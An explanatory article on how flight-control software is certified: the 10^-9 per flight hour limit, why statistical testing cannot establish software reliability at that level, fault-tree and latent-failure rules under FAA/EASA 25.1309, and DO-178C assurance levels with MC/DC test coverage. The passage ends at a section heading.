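# Statistical reliability evidence and formal proof in flight-control software certification

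## What "proven statistically" can mean for flight software

Before an airliner may carry passengers, a regulator must certify its design, including the software that moves its control surfaces. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Regulators require that any failure condition (a state of the aircraft that failures or errors bring about) that could destroy the aircraft be so rare that nobody expects it in the whole life of the type, which is about one in a billion, or 10^-9, per flight hour. People often conclude from this figure that flight-control software has been statistically proven safe, but they use that phrase to mean quite different things, and whether it is true depends on the meaning.

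In older airliners, cables and hydraulic linkages connect the pilot's controls to the elevators, which pitch the nose up and down, and to the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. A fly-by-wire aircraft puts computers between the controls and these surfaces. Sensors measure the movement of the stick, the airspeed, the attitude and the angle of the oncoming air. A program repeatedly takes new readings, calculates how far each surface should move and sends the commands to the actuators. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes 10 to 100 cycles a second as usual for such programs. Even at 10 cycles a second, the software runs through 360,000 cycles in a ten-hour flight.

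Flight-control software can fail by ceasing to respond or by sending a wrong command. The Columbian's *Feds require regular rebooting of Dreamliner* explained that three computer modules manage the flight-control surfaces on the Boeing 787. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016), a binding order to airlines, warned that all three might reset together after 22 days of continuous power, and that the surfaces would then briefly not respond to the crew. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) concerns the computer that drives the elevators and ailerons on the Airbus A320 family. The danger was an uncommanded elevator movement violent enough to overload the airframe. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that malfunctions and unintended actions are often more serious than loss of function. A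 backup can take over from a computer that stops responding, but a wrong command may do its damage before anyone can react.

To get flight software certified, the developer follows a prescribed process of writing requirements, reviewing, testing and documenting, which is stricter for software whose failure could do more harm. Regulators check that the developer has followed it. Certification does not involve measuring how often the software fails, and in most projects nobody proves the code mathematically. Developers have used formal methods, the mathematical analysis of programs, on some aircraft software, but Rushby reported that they had trouble getting certification credit for the work. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* similarly observes that critical software in general has numerical targets, but that there is usually no rigorous demonstration that software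 in the most critical roles meets them.

### Three claims under one phrase

Some people who say "proven statistically" mean the calculation that a manufacturer makes for the aircraft's systems. Engineers collect failure rates for the physical parts, such as sensors, processors, power supplies and actuators, and work out which combinations of failures would lead to a catastrophe. Redundancy is the main reason the calculated probability of catastrophe is so low. If two channels each fail about once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10). Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption that lets engineers build extremely reliable systems from less reliable components and calculate figures like 10^-9 for them. The calculation includes failure rates only for physical parts, not for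 software, so a mistake in the program does not change the result.

Others mean that the software itself has run for enough hours without failing to infer that its failure rate is probably below some bound. This is ordinary statistical inference, with a sample and a confidence level (how often the procedure would give a true bound if repeated many times). Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers it feasible to measure failure rates down to about 10^-4 this way, provided that testers draw their test cases with the same probabilities as real operation would. Assessors have done it for a nuclear reactor's protection system. The method is impractical for an airliner's target. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a single copy of a system that fails with probability 10^-9 on a ten-hour mission would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first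 failure. Even for modest targets, such as "fewer than one failure in a thousand demands", more evidence can raise confidence in the claim but will rarely remove all doubt, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011).

"Proven statistically" can also mean, more loosely, that airliners rarely crash and that software is seldom the cause. In 2011 Rushby could still write that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error, but in 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a flight-control function, acting on false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Even before those crashes, Rushby doubted that the safety record supported a rate of 10^-9 per hour. Software had played a part in several incidents, on programs that had flown far less than a billion hours, and from these Rushby guessed that the true rate might be around 10^-7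 per hour or worse.

Crash records are also a problematic measure of software reliability because most software failures do not end in a crash. On 30 October 2025, an A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude in cruise. According to the FAA, the autopilot stayed engaged, the loss was brief, and a malfunction of the elevator and aileron computer may have contributed. In a crash count, this flight is no different from any other that landed. The crash record depends on the crew, the backup channels and a good deal of luck as well as the software, and it does not show how much each contributed.

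Of the three claims, only the one about failure-free hours is a statistical claim about the program, and nobody can establish it at the 10^-9 level by testing alone.

### Random and systematic failure

The hardware calculation leaves software out because software fails for a different kind of reason. A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown. For example, the small vane on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle of the airflow can fail because its bearing wears, its heater burns out, or water gets into the connector. Nobody can tell which vane will fail next, but an operator with thousands of them can count the failures. If 20 vanes fail in two million hours of use, the rate is about one failure per 100,000 hours, and it is reasonable to expect similar vanes to keep failing at about that rate. Replacing the failed vane fixes the problem. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives;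 Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2025) describes a real case in another part of the system, in which hydraulic fluid contaminated an electronic card in a flight-control module of an Airbus A350 and the aircraft lost control of one outboard aileron surface.

A systematic failure follows from a mistake in requirements, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same circumstances recur. The 787's electrical system provides another example. Each of its generator control units contained a software counter that overflowed, or passed the largest number it could hold, after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then went into a failsafe mode. The FAA warned in the Federal Register (2015) that if the four main units had been powered up at the same time, all four would shut down together after 248 days, in any phase of flight, and the aircraft would lose all alternating current. Boeing found the problem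 in laboratory testing. The FAA did not give the counter's format, but the interval is consistent with a signed 32-bit counter that ticks a hundred times a second, which would overflow after 2^31 ticks, or 248.55 days.

Those units could all stop without any part breaking. A new unit contained the same counter as an old one, and a fifth unit would have stopped along with the other four. Multiplying four small failure probabilities to show that a total loss was practically impossible would have given an answer wrong by many orders of magnitude. The permanent fix in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) was new software for every generator control unit on the aircraft.

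Some failures involve both random physical events and design. After the A320's loss of altitude, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Butler and Finelli would count that as a physical failure, since they list electromagnetic fields and alpha particles among the causes of hardware failure. Yet Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* reported that the aircraft had the newest version of the computer's software, and that reverting to the previous version removed the risk. The radiation arrives at random, but the design determines whether corrupted data can reach the elevator, and this is the same for every aircraft with that design. The FAA's order covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, about 550 of which might need a modification or a replacement.

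### Why a program that always fails on the same input has a failure rate

Engineers call a mistake in the program a "fault" and observable wrong behaviour when the program runs a "failure". A fault is present from the first day, but it may never cause a failure if the input that would trigger it never occurs.

Software failures can have a frequency even though code does not wear out. If a program fails on an input today, it will fail on the same input, in the same internal state, tomorrow, and Butler and Finelli concede that the program taken on its own is either correct or incorrect. But a flight computer's inputs come from the weather, the pilots and the rest of the aircraft, and nobody knows in advance when an input that triggers a failure will arrive. That uncertainty is enough to let us describe failures with probabilities.

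A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, gives a minimal example, a program that reads a whole number, adds one and writes the result. It fails only on the largest number the machine can represent, where the addition overflows. How often it fails therefore depends on its inputs as well as its code. If the inputs are passengers' ages, it never fails. If they are drawn uniformly from all 32-bit integers, it fails about once in 4.3 billion runs. If another device sends the largest value to mean "no reading", it fails every time that device loses its signal.

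The same reasoning applies to aircraft, counted per flight. If a fault causes a failure only under a combination of conditions that occurs on one flight in ten million, and the average flight lasts two hours, the program fails about 5 × 10^-8 times per flight hour. On routes where that combination is ten times as common, the same code fails about 5 × 10^-7 times per flight hour. The mix of inputs and conditions that software meets in real use, with their frequencies, is its operational profile, and a failure rate for software is meaningful only for a particular profile.

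Butler and Finelli put this into a formula. Let p be the probability that any one input triggers a failure, K the number of inputs per hour and t the length of the mission in hours. The probability of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

With ten inputs a second and a ten-hour mission, Kt is 360,000. Keeping P at 10^-9 therefore requires p to be about 2.8 × 10^-15, or fewer than three bad inputs in a thousand trillion.

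The formula assumes that p stays the same over time, and Butler and Finelli warn that the problem gets harder if it doesn't. The 787's counter, for example, has no chance of overflowing for 248 days, or about 5,950 hours, and then is certain to overflow. A laboratory test totaling 10,000 hours would not reveal the overflow if ten units each ran for 1,000 hours, but would if one unit ran the full time without a break.

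Not every software failure is dangerous, either, so a failure rate is useful for certification only if it counts the failures that affect safety. *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard* (Johnsson, October 2026) describes a fault in new software for the 737's flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its planned route. If a pilot changes the programmed path after breaking off a landing, the autopilot can drop out of its vertical navigation mode into a simpler one. An FAA panel judged this no safety concern, because the pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear.

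### Requirement, specification and proof

A program's behaviour can be judged wrong only against a statement of what the software must do, called a requirement. Engineers derive requirements from the needs of the aircraft and write them mostly in ordinary language, tables and diagrams. In a proof, a specification is the precise statement of the property being proved. Someone has to translate the requirement into the specification, and the requirement may itself be mistaken.

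Rushby concluded from incident reports, with some support from anecdote, that essentially all flight-software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Manufacturers do not publish their internal data, so the sample contains only faults that got through every check and then caused an incident. Still, the finding explains how software can meet its requirements exactly and endanger the aircraft. In Rushby's example of fuel management, the requirements may prescribe how to pump fuel between the tanks, and the program may follow them exactly, but the pumping might not give the engines a steady supply or keep the aircraft's weight in balance.

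A formal proof shows that a program, or a model of one, has a specified property for all inputs that stated assumptions allow. Rushby describes the ingredients as a mathematical statement of the claim, a mathematical description of the software, and a proof that software tools generate or check. The claim can range from the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows, to full agreement with a detailed set of requirements. A proof covers every permitted input, including rare ones, instead of generalizing from a sample as testing does. It therefore doesn't require knowing how often each input occurs, and it doesn't produce a failure rate or a confidence level.

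A program that adds one to a 32-bit integer shows the difference between statistical testing and proof. A tester who feeds it a million evenly drawn inputs has about one chance in 4,300 of drawing the largest integer, the only input that gives a wrong answer, so the program will almost certainly pass every test. An attempt to prove that the output always equals the input plus one will fail because the claim is false, and a good tool will report the input that breaks it. The proof succeeds only with the added assumption that the input is never the largest integer, and someone then has to make sure that the rest of the system never supplies that value.

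The same holds for the 787's generators. An attempt to prove that the counter never overflows would have failed without the explicit assumption that no aircraft stays powered for 248 consecutive days, and nobody had reason to believe that of every airline. Before the new software was ready, the FAA in effect made the assumption true by ordering operators to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days.

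## The one-in-a-billion limit per flight hour and how compliance is calculated

Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and allows none to result from a single failure, but it does not state the one-in-a-billion limit. The section covers the equipment and systems of transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. Its current wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect in September of that year. The one-in-a-billion limit is in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to show compliance. The circular does not have the force of law, and an applicant (the company seeking certification for its design) may propose a different method.

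EASA's counterpart is CS 25.1309, part of its certification specifications for large aeroplanes. EASA adopted the rule's present approach to hidden failures in January 2020. Almost every organization that commented on the FAA's draft asked the FAA to match EASA's rule more closely, because a manufacturer seeking approval from both regulators would otherwise have to satisfy two sets of criteria for one design. The FAA largely agreed, and the two regulators now use the same severity classes and probability limits.

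### Severity classes and their limits

Engineers sort failure conditions into five classes by the harm they could do, and the permitted probability falls as the harm increases. Each figure in the table means "on the order of" that value.

| Class | Typical effects | Probability term | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | No limit |
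| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

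The probability terms are also defined in words. A probable condition is expected to happen at least once in the life of each airplane. A remote condition will probably not happen to any particular airplane but may happen several times among many airplanes of the type. An extremely remote condition may happen a few times in the life of the type, and an extremely improbable condition is not expected to happen at all.

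The figure in the last column is an average. In principle, it is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they fly. In practice, engineers usually take the probability of the condition on an average flight and divide it by the length of that flight in hours.

Classifying failure conditions takes judgment, and regulators have disagreed about how to do it. Canada's regulator argued that any death should make a condition catastrophic. The FAA kept the hazardous class for injuries or deaths among a small number of people, citing its own past decisions, industry practice and EASA's definitions. It also dropped a draft note that defined a "small number" of deaths as exactly one, after manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive. The estimated number of deaths can therefore determine whether a condition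 has to meet the 10^-7 or the 10^-9 limit. Flight-control failures are usually easier to classify, because under the FAA's circular any condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is normally catastrophic.

Until 2024, the FAA's official guidance was *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which had only minor, major and catastrophic classes. Its limit for catastrophic conditions was already 10^-9, but the major class ran from 10^-5 down to 10^-9, and applicants had to agree on a suitable figure with the FAA. Manufacturers later followed a 2002 draft that split the major class in two, and the 2024 rule made the split official.

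### Where 10^-9 comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the history in the FAA's circular, Britain's aviation authority took severe accidents to occur about once in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. It concluded that severe accidents on Concorde resulting from system design should happen less than once in ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour for all such causes together. Analyzing every hazard to check the total proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in its first circular on the subject, in 1982.

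Rushby derives the same number from the verbal definition. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in total. If each of ten subsystems has ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of these hundred is to happen in the life of the fleet, the probability of each can be at most about 10^-9 per hour.

The agreement between the two derivations is weaker support for the limit than it appears, because both assume 100 failure conditions, a round number that nobody arrived at by counting. Taken literally, the second derivation also allows for an accident, since 100 conditions, each exactly at the limit, would cause an average of one catastrophe in 10^7 flight hours, with about a 63 percent chance of at least one. For a catastrophe to be unexpected, most of the conditions have to be well below the limit.

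Rushby's assumed fleet of 100 aircraft is also far too small for the most popular types. If each of the roughly 2,000 A320-family aircraft on the US register alone flew as many hours as an aircraft in his example, they would accumulate about 2 × 10^8 hours, twenty times his total. Over those hours, a single condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour would have about an 18 percent chance of occurring, and a hundred such conditions would cause about 20 catastrophes on average.

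For a large fleet, the FAA's qualitative requirement is stricter than its numerical limit. The applicant is expected to show convincingly that a catastrophic condition will not occur in the life of all aircraft under the certificate, however many there are. The FAA has still kept the figure used for Concorde because it finds the safety manufacturers have achieved in service acceptable. This judgment covers the whole approach, including the design rules that accompany the figure.

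### The ban on single failures

The most important of those design rules is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. Engineers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight. A design in which a single valve could bring down the aircraft would be unacceptable even if the valve's calculated failure rate were 10^-12 per hour, which satisfies the numerical limit.

One argument for the ban is that nobody has to rely on failure rates that nobody can observe. With two separate channels, engineers need only the failure rates of ordinary parts, which operators can measure by counting failures, and good reason to think that the channels fail independently, which engineers can investigate by examining the design.

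The FAA allows an exception for a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude it simply would not happen. Applicants may not use probabilities to make this case. The FAA also wrote in its 1988 circular that experience with a part that had never failed in the way in question might be extensive but "can never be enough".

Some manufacturers have tried to loosen the ban. The 2024 rule also includes a new section on how system failures affect the loads on the airframe. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked the FAA to exclude from this section single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing supported keeping them in. The FAA refused because it said it had never accepted a single failure as extremely improbable and that doing so would reduce safety.

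Applicants must assume that a control surface or pilot control jams at any position it normally reaches, and show that the aircraft can still fly and land safely. Any further failures that would prevent this must have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. The FAA exempted these jams from the probability limits in 25.1309 because it considered it impractical to estimate how often they happen. EASA exempts them only from the ban on single failures, which is one of the few substantive differences that remain between the two agencies' rules.

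### From a hazard to a number

The calculation starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft, such as pitch control, were lost or malfunctioned. They consider the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew could do about it. The result is a list of failure conditions, each with a severity class but no probability yet.

If the pilots can recognize a failure and respond without excessive workload, the analysis may treat the correct response as certain, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to human error. A calculated probability of 10^-9 may therefore depend on every crew responding correctly and in time. In a 2020 law that followed the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the new circular includes guidance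 on this.

For each serious condition, the engineers then draw a fault tree, with the condition at the top and the failures that would produce it below. If several things must all fail to cause the condition, they multiply the probabilities, provided that the failures are independent. If any one of several failures is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small. Suppose the elevators stop responding if all the flight computers fail, or if both of two power supplies fail. The engineers multiply the probabilities within each group and add the two results. Each group is a minimal cut set, meaning a set of failures that together cause the condition, with none that could be left out.

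The lowest level of the fault tree contains the failure rates of individual parts. Engineers take these from the service history of the same or similar parts where they can, and use the rate for the middle of a part's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustively analyzing every component is not practical for a unit full of microcircuits. Engineers may instead analyze the unit by function and make up for the uncertainty with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure of the unit produces the dangerous condition.

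Some fault trees also include events outside the aircraft's systems. The circular has tables of values for such events, which applicants may use without further justification. For the probability that an aircraft will need its stall warning, the tables list 10^-2 per flight from in-service observation and 4 × 10^-6 from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The choice between these figures could change the calculated risk of missing a necessary stall warning by a factor of 2,500.

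A failure rate becomes a probability only when engineers multiply it by a time. For a part with a constant rate λ, the probability of failure within t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

where the approximation holds when λt is small. The time t is the exposure time, the period between the last moment when someone knows the part is working and the next. For a part that the system checks before every flight, this is the length of the flight.

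Finally, the engineers add up the probabilities of the cut sets and divide by the length of an average flight. If a failure matters only during landing, dividing by a ten-hour flight would make it look ten times less likely than it is on each landing, so the FAA has applicants divide the probability per flight by one hour. For twin-engine aircraft approved to fly far from a diversion airport, applicants must use the longest flight with the longest diversion instead of the average flight.

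### Three computers and one shared cause

Suppose that an airliner has three flight-control computers, that any one of them can control the aircraft, and that each fails once in 10,000 hours. On a five-hour flight, the probability that a particular computer fails is 10^-4 × 5 = 5 × 10^-4. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing all three on the same flight is

(5 × 10^-4)^3 = 1.25 × 10^-10

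Dividing by five hours gives 2.5 × 10^-11 per flight hour, which is 40 times better than the limit.

With only two computers, the result would be (5 × 10^-4)^2 / 5 = 5 × 10^-8, or 50 times the limit. If the aircraft had three computers but needed two of them to fly, the figure would be 3 × (5 × 10^-4)^2 / 5 = 1.5 × 10^-7, because losing any of the three possible pairs would be enough to cause failure. With three computers, when one working computer is enough, the average per hour grows with the square of the flight's duration, so a ten-hour flight gives 10^-10, four times the figure for five hours.

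Now add one cause that disables all three computers at once, such as a fluid leak in the bay that houses them, and suppose that it happens once in ten million hours. The total becomes

10^-7 + 2.5 × 10^-11 ≈ 10^-7

The shared cause is 4,000 times as likely as three separate failures, and it puts the aircraft at a hundred times the limit. A fourth computer in the same bay would not help, because it would reduce only the probability of separate failures. At this rate, the shared cause accounts for only one in a thousand of each computer's failures. To bring the total under 10^-9, it would have to account for fewer than one in 100,000, and no airline could confirm such a small fraction from its repair records.

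The rules treat a shared cause as a single failure. The FAA defines a single failure as any failure, or set of failures, that the applicant cannot show to be independent of one another. Three computers that one leak can disable therefore count as one part, and the design is unacceptable no matter how rare the leak is. The applicant must show that failures are independent before multiplying their probabilities.

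Applicants do this mostly by inspection and argument. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers inspect the aircraft area by area for equipment that could damage nearby equipment or that a mechanic could install wrongly. A particular risk analysis traces everything that an outside event, such as a bird strike, a burst tire or lightning, could damage. In a common mode analysis, engineers check whether supposedly separate failures combined in the fault tree could have a common origin, for example in manufacturing, maintenance or a shared sensor. Mistakes in requirements and design, like the 787's counter, can also be a common origin, although the FAA assigns them no rate.

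These analyses can find shared causes, but they cannot estimate the probability of causes that nobody thought of. The 2.5 × 10^-11 in the example is the probability of three independent failures, and it equals the probability of losing all three computers only if the analyses missed no important shared cause.

### Hidden failures

The FAA calls a failure latent if it goes unnoticed when it happens. If a backup valve sticks shut, for example, the aircraft still flies normally, but on every later flight a failure of the main valve would cause an accident. The exposure time of a latent failure is the interval between checks, which may cover hundreds of flights. A part that fails on average once in a million hours has a probability of about 10^-5 of being broken after ten hours without a check, and about 10^-3 after 1,000 hours.

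An average can hide the danger of a latent failure. Suppose the main valve fails at 10^-7 per hour and there is one chance in a hundred that the backup has already failed. The average probability of losing both is 10^-9 per hour, which meets the limit. But on the one aircraft in a hundred with a dead backup, the risk is 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the limit, and nobody knows which aircraft it is. The FAA wrote that inadequate standards for latent failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents, and that its earlier rules had not prevented the certification of an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one other failure could cause disaster.

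Under the 2024 rule, applicants must eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise minimize how long they can stay hidden. One acceptable way to minimize that time is to check often enough that the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks does not exceed 1/1000. Another is to show that the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight.

The rule is stricter where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must then show three things:

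- Adding further fault tolerance, such as another channel or a monitor, is impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has happened, the probability of a further failure that completes the catastrophe is remote, or about 10^-5 per hour.
- For each active failure (one that is not hidden), the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1/1000.

These conditions apply in addition to the 10^-9 limit. A design that only just met the last two would have a combined probability of about 10^-5 × 10^-3 = 10^-8 per hour, ten times the limit. If the hidden failure has a probability of 1/1000, the other failure must therefore have a probability of no more than about 10^-6 per hour. If the other failure has a probability of 10^-5 per hour, the hidden failure must have a probability of no more than about 1/10,000.

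A worked example in the FAA's circular, for a 2.5-hour flight, shows that a design can meet the overall limit and still be rejected. An active failure with a rate of 10^-7 per hour combines with a hidden one that has a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour and can go undetected for 1,000 hours. The probability of both is 2.5 × 10^-7 × 4 × 10^-3 = 10^-9 per flight, or 4 × 10^-10 per flight hour, which is within the limit. But the design does not comply, because the hidden failure has a probability of 4/1000. Checking for it every 250 hours would reduce that to 1/1000. In another part of the example, either of two active failures would cause the catastrophe once a certain hidden failure was present. Those combinations are well within 10^-9, but the rates of the active failures add up to 3 × 10^-5 per hour, which is too high.

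The FAA first proposed to put the 1/1000 limit into the rule for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes avionics, objected that the limit would apply even where three or four other failures also had to happen before anyone was in danger. The FAA accepted the point and moved the general version into its guidance, so the figure is binding only for the two-failure case. The guidance allows an exception where meeting 1/1000 would require mechanics to do invasive work on the flight line, since the added risk of a maintenance error may outweigh the benefit and a longer interval with a check in a workshop may be safer. Where the calculation depends on a periodic check, the applicant may have to make the check a mandatory maintenance task. The calculated probability is valid only as long as airlines carry out the check.

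### How much weight the numbers carry

The FAA states all the limits as "on the order of" a value because, it says, component failure rates are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. A calculated probability may exceed the 10^-7 and 10^-9 limits by a factor of three, so 3 × 10^-9 can pass the 10^-9 limit, and the FAA may accept a larger factor in particular cases. For the 10^-5 limit, the allowance is a factor of two.

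Redundancy magnifies errors in the estimated failure rates. In the three-computer example, if each computer failed twice as often as estimated, the combined failure probability would be eight times higher. If each failed about 3.4 times as often, which is a fairly modest error for a new unit with little service history, the whole forty-fold margin would be gone. When applicants cannot validate an important assumption, the FAA wants them to either build in extra conservatism or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong.

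For a catastrophic condition in a very simple and conventional installation, the FAA may accept engineering judgment without a calculation, supported by the degree of redundancy, the independence of the channels and the record of the technology. It may do the same for a complex system if the applicant can rigorously establish that the system closely resembles an approved one. A calculation without qualitative analysis, however, is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable.

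The figures are also meant only for what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, in practice mainly failures whose frequency engineers can estimate from data. The agency adds that the figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. Neither 10^-9 nor 10^-9 multiplied by a hundred failure conditions predicts how often an airliner will crash, because the calculation leaves out pilot error and design mistakes, both of which cause accidents.

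The FAA warns that a calculated probability of 10^-9 per flight hour is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. If the probability really were 10^-9 per hour, there would be only about one chance in a thousand of seeing the condition in an aircraft type's first million flight hours. If it does occur that early, the most likely explanation is that the fault tree left something out.

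## Why software gets an assurance level instead of a failure rate

Engineers drawing a fault tree eventually reach the software. If the three flight-control computers in the example above all run the same program, a mistake in it is a shared cause of failure, like the fluid leak, but the engineers have no repair records to estimate its rate from.

The FAA does not ask for a software failure rate. Its circular on system design classifies a mistake in requirements, design or code as an "error", which may cause failures but is not itself a failure. Engineers can find errors in simple equipment by testing everything it can do. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible or take too many tests for complex systems, so it lets applicants rely on "development assurance" instead. Development assurance is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected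 their errors.

A failure condition's severity class determines the probability limit for hardware and the assurance level for software, which sets how rigorous the software work must be. Level A is for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, level B for hazardous conditions, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Level E software has no effect on safety. The engineers who assess the safety of the aircraft's systems assign the level, and the software developers then do the work it requires.

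### Levels and objectives

DO-178C lists that work. RTCA, an American standards organization, wrote it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 2011 as the year of the current version. DO-178C differs little from DO-178B of 1992 because the committee had instructions to keep the two compatible. Most of the new material went into supplements, including DO-333 on formal methods.

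The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that software meets the regulations. Applicants may propose another, but those who choose this one must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* likewise expects applicants to satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

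An objective is a result that the developer must achieve, such as "the source code complies with the low-level requirements". Developers may choose how to achieve it, subject to the regulator's approval. For some objectives, DO-178C also requires independence, which generally means that someone other than the person who produced the work must check it.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | With independence | Main additions to the level below |
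|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | The strictest test coverage, and checks on instructions that the compiler adds |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Stricter test coverage, and checks that the design suits the computer and can be verified |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Detailed requirements, checks on the source code, basic test coverage |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | Requirements, tests against them, control of versions |
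| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | |

Older descriptions give the DO-178B figures of 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for levels A to D. Sources also disagree about how many objectives require independence. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists 33, 21 and 8 at levels A, B and C. The lower figures in the table fit the detailed breakdown in *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C. At level B, *Explicate '78* lists ten independent checks of requirements, code and data and three of test coverage, and five quality-assurance objectives bring the total to 18. Rapita's figures are three higher at every level, possibly because it counted DO-178C's three objectives on dealing with the certification authority as independent.

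### One requirement on its way through level A

An airliner's flight-control software might be required to protect the aircraft from stalling. If the aircraft is in the air and either its angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) is too high or its airspeed is too low, the software must limit the pilot's nose-up command.

The developers first turn this into a high-level software requirement with exact thresholds. Someone who did not write it checks that it complies with the system requirement, is accurate and consistent, and uses correct calculations. Reviewers also check that the aircraft's computer can carry it out and that a test could show whether the software meets it. If the developers add something, such as a half-second delay so that gusts do not trigger the limit, they must report it to the engineers who assess the aircraft's safety, because the delay could create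 a hazard.

Low-level requirements come next and are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. A reviewer other than the programmer checks the code against these requirements. Testers then write tests from the requirements, covering both normal values and abnormal ones, such as a missing airspeed reading. They test the executable program because the compiler might introduce mistakes when it translates the source code. They run some of the tests on the type of computer the aircraft will carry.

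While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines MC/DC as showing, by running the program, that each condition in a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome.

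The stall protection has a decision with three conditions:

(angle too high or speed too low) and in the air

According to Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage*, two tests are enough to give every condition and the decision itself both values in a decision of this form. One makes all three conditions true, and the other makes all three false. But if the programmer forgot the brackets, in many programming languages the decision would mean "angle too high, or (speed too low and in the air)", because "and" is evaluated before "or". Both tests would still pass, and the program would wrongly limit the pilot's command on the ground whenever the angle reading was high.

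MC/DC requires at least four tests here, for example these:

| Angle too high | Speed too low | In the air | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Limit |
| No | Yes | Yes | Limit |
| No | No | Yes | Do not limit |
| Yes | No | No | Do not limit |

The first and third rows differ only in the angle and give different results, so the angle affects the result by itself. The second and third rows show the same for the speed, and the first and fourth for being in the air. The fourth row also exposes the missing brackets, because the faulty program would limit the command there. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, while testing every combination takes 1,024.

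Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss a mistake. If the programmer wrote "exactly one of" where the requirement means "either or both", the program would pass all four tests, and the tests would achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. In flight, the protection would switch off when the angle was too high and the speed too low at the same time, which is when the pilots need it most. A test with all three conditions true would reveal the fault, but MC/DC does not require one.

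According to Rushby, MC/DC also has two less obvious benefits. It encourages detailed requirements, because testers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. They can reach every branch only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. It also helps find code without a purpose, which could do something unexpected in flight, since a branch that no test reaches may be such code. DO-178C mostly doesn't explain the purposes of its objectives, so an applicant who has to satisfy the "intent" of MC/DC with an alternative might reproduce the thorough testing but lose the other two benefits.

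The developers also have to control every version of every document and program so that they can show which tests apply to which code. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that before they rely on a tool's output without checking it, the project must qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be trusted for that use.

### The number beside level A

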